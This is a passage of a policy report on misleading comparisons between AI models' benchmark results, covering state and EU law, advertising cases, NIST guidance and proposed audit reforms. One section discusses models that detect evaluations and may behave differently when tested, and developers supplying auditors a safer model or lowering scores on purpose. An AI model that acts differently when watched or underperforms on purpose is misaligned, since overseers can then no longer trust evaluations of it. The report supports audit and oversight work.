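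The team scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, many of them developers' own, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so an auditor who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work could still get a 2 for that item. The reports are also old by now, but the same gaps persist in places. Anthropic names the testers and judges in its section on Petri but doesn't state who paid for the comparison.

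### When the developer knows the test is coming

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the AI equivalent, the "Volkswagen problem", on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the website Lawfare. A developer could train a model for an expected test, or give the auditor a safer version than customers get.

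Keeping the test private and choosing the sample late make it harder to train a model for it. An auditor can check for a substituted model by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers of the model sold with those of the version supplied for the audit. This takes many prompts because answers vary from run to run. At AAL-2, auditors would develop statistical signatures of the models for this purpose.

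These checks mostly catch carelessness and crude substitution. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-2 auditors still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors would account for the company's use of computing power, which should reveal a major undisclosed training run. AAL-4 adds surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

A model may also behave differently during a test without anyone having planned it. When AISI asked Mythos 5 to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness and saw no dramatic change in its behaviour. This is reassuring, but only someone with access to the model's internals can run the experiment.

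By November, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A comparison needs such an estimate for both models. If Heron behaves better when it detects a test and Kestrel doesn't, Heron's lead will shrink in ordinary use.

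### How an audit can produce its own result

One way to audit a benchmark is to edit its questions and see whether the scores change when they should. Rewording a question shouldn't affect the score, while reversing its meaning usually should. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of this kind and found errors that would have changed its conclusions but would not have been visible in the published numbers.

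In one case, the evaluation software changed the labels on multiple-choice answers, but the program that scored the model still used the original ones. The scores stayed the same, so the model would have looked robust to a change it was never tested on. In another, the software could extract an answer from only 44% of a model's responses and marked the rest wrong. On CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, the program counted the stereotypical sentence as the correct choice, so a model's score of 99% wrongly looked like near-perfect fairness.

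The team introduced one of the errors while fixing another. The new scoring program looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next words. It usually found neither, so it gave the same default answer no matter how the team reworded the question. The team noticed this only when they inspected the raw probabilities behind the scores.

Even when the code is correct, a score can be hard to interpret. On BBQ, a test of social bias, one model's score didn't change when the team swapped the groups that people in the questions belonged to. This could reflect guessing rather than fairness, because the model scored only 34% on questions with three options, about what it would get by chance.

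Li and colleagues propose six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six, because two of the checks were still proposals. The study covers two small open models and five benchmarks, with 200 questions from each and a single random seed. It shows that these errors happen in practice, but not how common they are.

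They ask auditors to publish a log of every error they find, with the results it affected, the scores before and after the fix, and whether the error came from the original software or from a repair. The log takes little work to keep, and readers should probably question the thoroughness of a long audit that reports no errors.

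## What do laws and official standards already require?

The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, don't set rules for comparing a model's test scores with a competitor's. They deal with catastrophic or "systemic" risks, so they apply to a comparison only when it concerns such a risk. Advertising law covers ordinary claims about performance, but it is enforced only when someone brings a case. Official guidance, which is voluntary, gives the most detailed advice on fair comparisons.

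### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report needs only seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card that includes all this satisfies the law, even without a comparison with competitors.

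The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's own models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

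This ban can apply to some comparisons. In a made-up example, Northgate falsely claims that its model Heron gives less help with biological weapons than Southmoor's Kestrel. The ban would probably apply. It might not apply if Northgate falsely claimed that Heron gives human hackers less help, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts largely on its own. It also might not apply if Northgate told the truth about Heron but exaggerated Kestrel's dangers.

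Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. This would protect a tester who made an understandable mistake in setting up a competitor's model. Legislators added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

| Law | In force | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
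| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors; reportedly the state attorney general | Reportedly $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Since August 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

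A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California can fine. The ban on false statements also covers developers with revenue below $500 million, but they can't be fined. California also has no auditor, so the attorney general will probably depend on journalists, researchers and employees to notice violations. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation.

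New York's law largely copies California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same seven basic items and a similar ban on false statements, so a comparison that falls outside the California law will probably fall outside this one too. The law takes effect in January, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Legislators have cut its penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

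Illinois's law is the first in the US to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the requirement begins on January 1, 2028. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. The penalty figure in the table is less certain because it comes from a vendor blog, Tech Jacks Solutions, which published it before the governor signed the bill and warned readers to check it against the text.

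Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. That description fits safety procedures but probably not comparison tables, because a compliance auditor checks whether Northgate has met its obligations, and none of them requires it to compare Heron fairly with Kestrel.

One exception is when a developer's safety framework refers to competitors, as OpenAI's does. An Illinois auditor could reasonably ask for the evidence behind a decision to relax safeguards because a competitor's were weak. In California, a large developer that breaks its framework, or misleads the public about following it, already risks a fine.

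### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that offers developers one way to meet these duties. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's full text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't follow it must still comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

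Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report is more demanding than most model cards. It must contain:

- all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
- how the developer ran and scored each test, and how it drew out the model's full abilities
- how the scores compare with human performance, where such figures exist, and between versions and settings of the model
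- at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

The list doesn't include competitors' scores. Five examples are also too few to reveal most faults. If a grading error affects one answer in ten, five random examples have a 41% chance of including an affected answer. The AI Office can ask for more, though it would need a reason to be suspicious.

The public sees much less, because developers publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A regulator might therefore know that a comparison in a public model card is misleading when customers do not.

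Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched for qualified ones and found none. The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A testing firm that earned much of its income from that developer would probably not qualify. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate length for most evaluations.

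After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against them for publishing, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rules help anyone who wants to rerun a developer's safety tests.

The developer also may not store test questions and answers from pre-release evaluations without the evaluator's permission. When ARC Prize declined to run verified tests of Claude Fable 5, it wanted a similar promise from Anthropic. But the European rule covers only tests of systemic risk, so it wouldn't have applied to ARC Prize's puzzles.

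### When a low score is useful

The code reduces these duties if a developer can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer then doesn't need external evaluators, a public summary of the report, or updates to the report every six months. This is the clearest case of a comparison between models having legal consequences.

Suppose Northgate wants to release a smaller model, Heron Mini, with Heron as the reference for the risk of biological weapons. It must show three things:

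- Heron Mini creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, all its scores are equal to or lower than Heron's, within a negligible margin of error.
- Northgate knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Heron must have gone through the full risk assessment or have been on the market before July 2025. If Heron later loses its status as a safe reference, Northgate has six months to find another or put Heron Mini through the full process.

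A competitor's model could in principle serve as the reference, but this would rarely work in practice. Northgate would need "sufficient visibility" into details such as Kestrel's architecture and safeguards, which Southmoor is unlikely to share. Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 3.6 Flash was no more capable than its own Gemini 3.1 Pro is the kind the code allows. xAI's argument that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the industry's frontier in hacking would be much harder to make under the code.

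The provision gives Northgate a reason to want a low score for Heron Mini, whereas in a launch table it wants the highest score possible. It could lower the score by using a weak harness or low reasoning effort. The code guards against this by requiring developers to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities. The AI Office can also compare the scores in the Model Report with those in the launch post. If Heron Mini scored markedly better in the launch post, Northgate would have to explain why.

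A better model can also match or score below the reference by chance. On a test with 100 tasks, a model that is truly 5 points better would do so about a quarter of the time. Requiring every score to be no higher than the reference's reduces this risk, as does the wide safety margin the code requires when measurements are uncertain. But a single small benchmark shouldn't be enough to exempt a model from outside testing.

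Another clause does allow a comparison with a competitor's model. A developer doesn't have to meet the code's cybersecurity requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can get for free. However, the clause doesn't specify which tests should determine whether one model is less capable than another.

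### What advertising law adds

Most rows in a launch table concern programming, office work or mathematics. The frontier laws don't cover these results, but advertising law does. In the US, a company needs evidence for an objective claim when it makes the claim, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company has none.

In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, although it marketed the tool for text of all kinds. Many claims about AI models have the same weakness, in that the developer measures a narrow skill but advertises a broad one.

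The FTC's final order requires Workado to have and keep "competent and reliable evidence" for any future claim about how well its detectors work, and to report on its compliance for four years. These terms include no fine, but each violation of the order could cost up to $53,088. The case is a warning to other companies, but its scope is uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing. Nobody yet knows whether one run on 113 tasks, without error bars, would be enough to support a claim that a model beats its competitor.

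A year earlier, the Texas attorney general had alleged that Pieces Technologies advertised its AI with false or misleading error rates, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The Dallas company's AI summarizes hospital patients' records, and four major hospitals were giving it patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. It would have had to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe error in any of them to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

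For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It also can't conceal financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. If every AI developer had to follow these terms, readers would know the denominator of each "hallucination rate" and which endorsements companies had paid for.

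The agreement's terms bind only Pieces. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. But the agreement was not a financial settlement, according to a company release reported by Healthcare Dive. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate.

Workado and Pieces got into trouble over claims about their own products, not over comparisons with named competitors. The main American law on such comparisons is the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets a company sue a competitor for false or misleading advertising about either company's products. The company suing can seek damages and a court order to stop the advertisement. Customers can't sue under this provision, so enforcement depends on companies like Southmoor.

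A company like Southmoor might hesitate to sue because it would probably have to hand over its own test records, and its own comparison tables may have similar flaws. American courts also treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer relies on. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model might well count as puffery. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3 would not, because anyone can check it against the scores.

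European law is stricter as written. The EU's 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising permits comparisons only of features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". A score on an internal benchmark that nobody else can inspect may not count as verifiable. National courts and authorities enforce the directive, and penalties vary by country.

### Official guidance

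The guidance comes closest to describing a fair comparison, but nobody checks whether developers follow it, and there is no penalty if they don't. NIST published a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts, which cover choosing what to measure, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. International guidance published in July still cited the draft version. (AI 800-3, NIST's separate report on statistics, is final.)

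The draft asks evaluators to make results comparable, document their settings, share details of individual questions and qualify their claims. A developer that followed this advice would avoid many of the problems in today's tables. Critics mostly objected that the draft did not ask for enough.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that accuracy is a poor guide to reliability. The researchers had evaluated 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Suppose two models, Heron and Kestrel, both score 70% on a set of 100 tasks. If Heron fails the same 30 tasks every time, a customer can learn not to give it those tasks, but if Kestrel fails a different 30 on each run, the customer can't trust it with any particular task. The researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement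 and to warn evaluators against inferring reliability from a single run.

Eighteen civil rights and other advocacy groups raised a different objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas by race. It concluded that evaluators make the most important decisions at the start, when they choose what to measure, and that the draft offers no explicit guidance on discrimination. A table could follow all of the draft's technical recommendations and still omit the differences between groups of people that the original model cards were meant to reveal.

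In August NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until October 6. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The draft presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. An AI system goes through a set of "events", which produce data on the qualities the organisation cares about. A bank could use the method to compare Heron and Kestrel on its own software. But if Northgate and Southmoor each designed their own assessment, the results would probably not be comparable, because the framework lets each organisation measure different things.

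The July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is meant for third-party evaluators, not developers. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Under the guidance, evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way, but they may use different prompts and settings to produce each model's answers if they want to know the best that each can do.

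The network also recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions and reporting results only on another. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, though it accepts that this is only a rule of thumb. The split prevents a tester from trying many prompts and reporting the luckiest result, but it leaves few questions for scoring when the test is small. If Northgate followed the suggestion, it would have 20 to 30 of Mend's 100 public tasks left for the published score. With 25 tasks and a score of 60%, the standard error would be about 10 points, far more than Heron's 4-point lead.

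The network's advice on checking results could bias independent reruns. It tells evaluators to compare early results with developers' published scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a faulty setup can make a model perform worse. But evaluators who look for mistakes only when the scores disagree will tend to make corrections that move their results closer to the developer's. They should check their setup just as carefully when the scores match.

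The guidance also leaves out much of what launch tables contain. It excludes tests of safeguards, resistance to attack and tendencies such as dishonesty, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so readers can't use it to judge whether a 2-point lead means anything.

### A comparison that no rule would stop

Suppose Northgate tests Heron on six programming benchmarks, finds that it beats Kestrel on three, and publishes only those three results. It copies Kestrel's scores accurately from Southmoor's website and describes the settings in a footnote. Its headline is "Heron beats Kestrel on three leading coding benchmarks".

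Every number is accurate, but many readers will conclude that Heron is better at programming. The California and New York laws don't apply, because the claim doesn't concern risks to people's lives. An Illinois auditor would have no reason to examine it, and Northgate wouldn't have to include it in a European Model Report unless the tests were relevant to a systemic risk. The FTC would find evidence for each score. NIST would advise Northgate to qualify the claim, but Northgate could decline.

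A safety comparison can fall outside these rules just as easily. If Northgate tested Heron with its filters on and Kestrel without any, it could truthfully report that hidden instructions worked less often on Heron. Most such attacks cause ordinary harm, such as a leaked email or an unwanted payment, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

Southmoor could still sue, arguing that a true statement was misleading. European law, which requires the compared features to be representative, would give it a better argument than American law would. But Southmoor would first have to find out about the three missing benchmarks, and no rule requires Northgate to disclose them.

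## Which rules would make these claims trustworthy?

Drug companies and computer makers also test their products against competitors' and advertise the results. Both industries adopted rules after those results proved unreliable. The rules helped most where someone outside the company could see which tests it had planned, which it had run, and how it had run them.

### Whose drug wins?

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two physicians read the abstracts of 30 trials funded by drug companies, with the drugs' names and doses hidden, and judged which drug had come out ahead. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of them. Sometimes two drugs each beat the other in trials funded by their own makers. Peer review doesn't seem to have prevented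 this, since the sponsor's drug also won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts.

A company could get such results without inventing any data. Risperidone worked best at about 4–8 mg a day, and higher doses caused more side effects. Its manufacturer used 2–6 mg in some of its own trials, while several competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials often capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose. Some reports mentioned unfavourable results only in a single sentence at the end, or left them out.

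Comparison tables for AI models can involve choices much like those that may bias antipsychotic trials towards the sponsor's drug. For example, a developer might run a competitor's model at the wrong effort setting or drop a benchmark after its own model loses. Heres and colleagues cautioned that they couldn't prove that such choices had caused the drug trials to favor sponsors. They wanted regulators to check trial plans for bias, according to Pink Sheet's *Antipsychotic Trials Biased Towards Sponsor's Drug, Study Suggests*.

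Medicine relied mainly on a different rule, registration. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the investigators stated on a public register, before enrolling patients, what they would measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the American register opened, 17 found a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Registration probably explains part of that fall, though better standard care may also have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

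Many investigators still break the rules. A 2009 study found that the main outcome in the published paper differed from the registered one in 31% of 147 properly registered trials. A 2020 study found that only 41% of trials required by US law to report results within a year did so.

### What computer makers agreed on

SPEC, a consortium founded in 1988, publishes benchmarks for processors, and its members include competing manufacturers. On its main processor benchmark, companies must report a "base" score, using the same compiler settings for every program in a given language. They may also report a "peak" score, with settings tuned for each program. They report the slower of two runs or the median of three, so they can't benefit from one lucky run. Anyone who publicly compares SPEC results must give their source and date.

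These rules didn't stop companies from tuning their products to the test. In 2024 SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as invalid because an Intel compiler had used prior knowledge of one benchmark program to speed up that program in a way that would rarely help other software.

MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, makes a similar distinction. In its "closed" division, all entrants run essentially the same AI model, while in the "open" division they can change it. Entrants submit their code and settings, competitors can object before the results are published, and a label shows whether customers can already buy the system. That label would have been useful when Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 at a setting that customers couldn't yet use. But MLPerf is voluntary, and some AI chip makers have not taken part.

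Database companies went further through the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), whose rules typically require a certified auditor to approve a result before the company publishes it, with a full report that includes the price of the system. Competitors then have 60 days to challenge it. In 2009 Oracle advertised that it was faster than IBM before it had an approved result, so the TPC fined it $10,000 and told it to withdraw the advertisement. The fine was trivial for Oracle, but the TPC ruled publicly on a misleading comparison, which nobody does for AI model cards.

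Some database companies also tried to prevent comparisons. In 1983 David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Several competitors copied these "DeWitt clauses", which let a company publish its own tests while preventing others from publishing theirs. Databricks dropped its clause in 2021.

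### Registering tests and reporting every run

In the earlier example, Northgate tested Heron on six programming benchmarks but published only the three on which Heron beat Kestrel. If the models were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, Heron would win at least three of the six about 66% of the time. Registration would prevent this selective reporting by requiring Northgate to list all six benchmarks in advance.

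Registering an AI test takes little effort, but it is easier to game than registering a drug trial. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret, because it needs hospitals and patients, whereas Northgate can run a benchmark overnight and register it after seeing the score. Registration therefore works best when an outside tester holds the tasks and runs them only after the developer has registered. Northgate could also register 60 benchmarks and advertise its best three, but readers could then see that it had left out the other 57.

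Developers may worry that a public register would reveal an unreleased model to competitors. They could publish only a hash of the plan at first, as testers can for private questions, and release the plan at launch. A developer could drop a test that turned out to be broken but would have to explain why.

Requiring developers to report every run would stop them from publishing only the luckiest of ten scores, but applied literally, the rule would be unworkable because they test their models constantly during training. A more practical rule would require them to report every complete run of the released version, plus the number of other variants, prompts and harnesses they tried. Developers could still cheat, most obviously by classifying a bad run as debugging.

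Automatic logs make this harder, especially if an auditor can compare them with records of computer use. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Records that a company assembles after an auditor asks for them are much weaker evidence.

### Two scores, a right of reply and public corrections

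SPEC's two kinds of score would suit AI models. Each model would get a compulsory score in a common harness, and the developer could add a second score for each model in its best setup. Readers would then see how much of a lead came from the developer's own software. Running both tests could double the cost, which matters for long agent tasks. Developers would also train their models to do well in the common harness, and that harness might suit one company's model better than another's. The second score would limit this unfairness, provided developers had to advertise the two scores together.

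A developer needs its competitor's help to produce the best-setup score. Under a right of reply, Northgate would send Southmoor its settings and results for Kestrel before publishing them. Southmoor could then point out mistakes, such as the coordinate problem Meta suspected when it tested Grok. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a similar chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions.

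Southmoor could abuse this right by stalling, raising trivial objections or using the warning to time its own launch. It should therefore get a short deadline, perhaps five working days, and no veto. It should see Kestrel's results but not Heron's. Northgate would publish any reply beside the table and couldn't treat silence as agreement.

Public corrections are the easiest of these reforms. A developer that changes a published score or chart would keep the old version available and give the date and reason for the change. This would have addressed the complaint about Anthropic's revised chart for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer might still be quick to correct errors that make it look worse and slow to correct those that make it look better, so the rule needs a deadline, counted from when someone reports the error.

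Even an accurate comparison can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A developer could likewise mark a comparison as expired when either model changes.

### Who gets access, and who pays?

None of these rules helps if outsiders can't test the models. Guaranteed access would let qualified evaluators use a model at launch, publish without permission and have their questions deleted afterwards. Such access would have resolved the ARC Prize Foundation's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5. Experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop also called for legal protections for outside evaluators, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

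The developer would have to pay for computing and security, and accept some risk of leaks or misuse. It could undermine the rule by approving evaluators slowly or giving them a version of the model with stricter filters than the one customers get.

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may also soften their criticism. A commenter on the post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* raised this concern, and someone replying for Redwood Research agreed that it was "pretty concerning". Redwood is less exposed because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers, and losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

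Money creates a similar dependence. No single donor provides as much as half the funding of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*. But five developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models. Such gifts are hard to avoid entirely because testing leading models is expensive.

A levy on large developers could fund a neutral body that chooses and pays the testers. Developers could then no longer hire the most lenient firm, though they would surely lobby the body that controlled the money. Government funding has its own risks, as the White House's restrictions on CAISI showed.

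### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress for compulsory outside checks is the *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. It sorts frontier model developers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
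| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus a report at least every six months from a licensed verifier on whether the framework is adequate |

Several provisions would make the checks harder to manipulate. A developer couldn't make an auditor's pay depend on the findings. The licensed verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The verifier would have to state any material limits on its access. The government could also order another assessment to reproduce the findings.

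The bill also forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its report on a new model, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. This could prohibit cherry-picking, since accurate but selective figures can convey a false impression. But the rule covers only the subjects that the report must include, such as assessments of catastrophic risk. Comparisons with competitors aren't among them, so Northgate could still advertise its three programming wins. Congress could fix this by adding any published comparison with a competitor to the required subjects.

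A very large developer would choose its own verifier. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and expects competition to improve quality. King argues that no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, and that a careless verifier could lose its licence. The second argument is more convincing, because a developer that worries about the result may well prefer a verifier that is quick, competent and lenient.

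Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent such shopping. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors", based on the board the US created to oversee financial auditors after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Brundage also worries that audit firms will produce large numbers of low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

King points out two loopholes. A company could spend more than $10 billion on AI and still escape the strictest checks because it had no revenue. The government could also raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

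In September OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which tracks the bill, listed no action since July, when the bill was referred to two House committees. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

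### Objections

Small developers can't afford much of this. The most limited audit would cost less than 0.1% of the $1 billion that a "large" developer spends, but it could ruin a start-up. So the duties should depend on the developer's size and what it claims. The rules could require any developer that compares its model with a competitor's to publish its logs and settings, but require an audit only from large ones. A small company that made no comparison would have no duties.

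Some tests are too dangerous to publish in full. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact dangerous details if they gave the public a reason and gave the government an unredacted copy. Auditors could also assess a private test and publish only their rating of its quality, and Brundage suggests using BenchRisk, a system for rating benchmarks, to do this.

Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on. SPEC, MLPerf and the TPC show that rivals can run common tests through an organisation with public rules. An agreement to suppress unflattering comparisons or coordinate launch dates would be much harder to defend, so developers should probably exchange replies through a neutral body and never share prices or release plans.

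Developers will also optimize for any compulsory test, as Intel did with its compiler. Fresh private tasks and varied methods help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside assessors can check whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different testing strategy. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remains very difficult. A licensed verifier using a poor test would only give official backing to a bad result.

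The most serious objection to these rules is that developers might stop publishing comparisons. Companies now publish far fewer TPC results than they did in the 1990s, and the cost of the process is probably one reason, so the rules should start with cheap disclosures. They should also cover any claim to be better or safer than competitors, however vague. Otherwise, a developer could replace a checkable table with a slogan such as "the world's safest model". If some developers still stopped publishing, outside testers would continue to compare their models, as long as they had access.

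### One safety comparison, fully disclosed

Suppose Northgate wants to tell customers that hidden instructions fool Heron less often than Kestrel. It could publish the following table with the claim.

| Item | Northgate's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Result | Attacks succeeded against Heron in 8 of 100 tasks and against Kestrel in 12, with one attempt per task |
| Registration | Northgate filed its plan on 2 November 2026, a week before the test. The plan also included a ten-attempt version |
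| Models | heron-2026-10-20 and kestrel-2026-09-14, through their public services, on 9–10 November |
| Settings | Default safety filters on, highest reasoning effort, 200,000 tokens per task and the same public harness for both |
| Source of the attacks | Northgate's staff wrote them, using an older Heron model for practice, and kept them out of Heron's training data |
| Uncertainty | Attacks on five tasks fooled both models, three fooled only Heron and seven fooled only Kestrel. The 95% interval for Heron's lead is −2 to +10 points |
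| Ten attempts per task | Attacks succeeded against Heron in 31 tasks and against Kestrel in 30 |
| Ordinary work | Without attacks, Heron completed 88 of the tasks and Kestrel 90 |
| Other runs | No other runs of the released Heron. Attacks on three earlier variants succeeded in 9, 11 and 12 tasks |
| Southmoor's reply | Southmoor recommends an optional file-screening feature. With it on, attacks succeeded against Kestrel in 9 tasks |
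| Outside check | Northgate paid a testing firm a fixed fee to mark 30 random transcripts again, and the firm agreed with all 30 marks |
| Withheld | The text of the attacks, which evaluators can obtain under a confidentiality agreement |
| Corrections | None so far. Northgate will list any here, with the date and the old figure |

Northgate's original figures, 8% and 12%, are still accurate. But the interval includes zero, the lead disappears with ten attempts, and it shrinks to one point when Kestrel runs as Southmoor recommends. A fair headline would be that the test found no clear difference between the two models.
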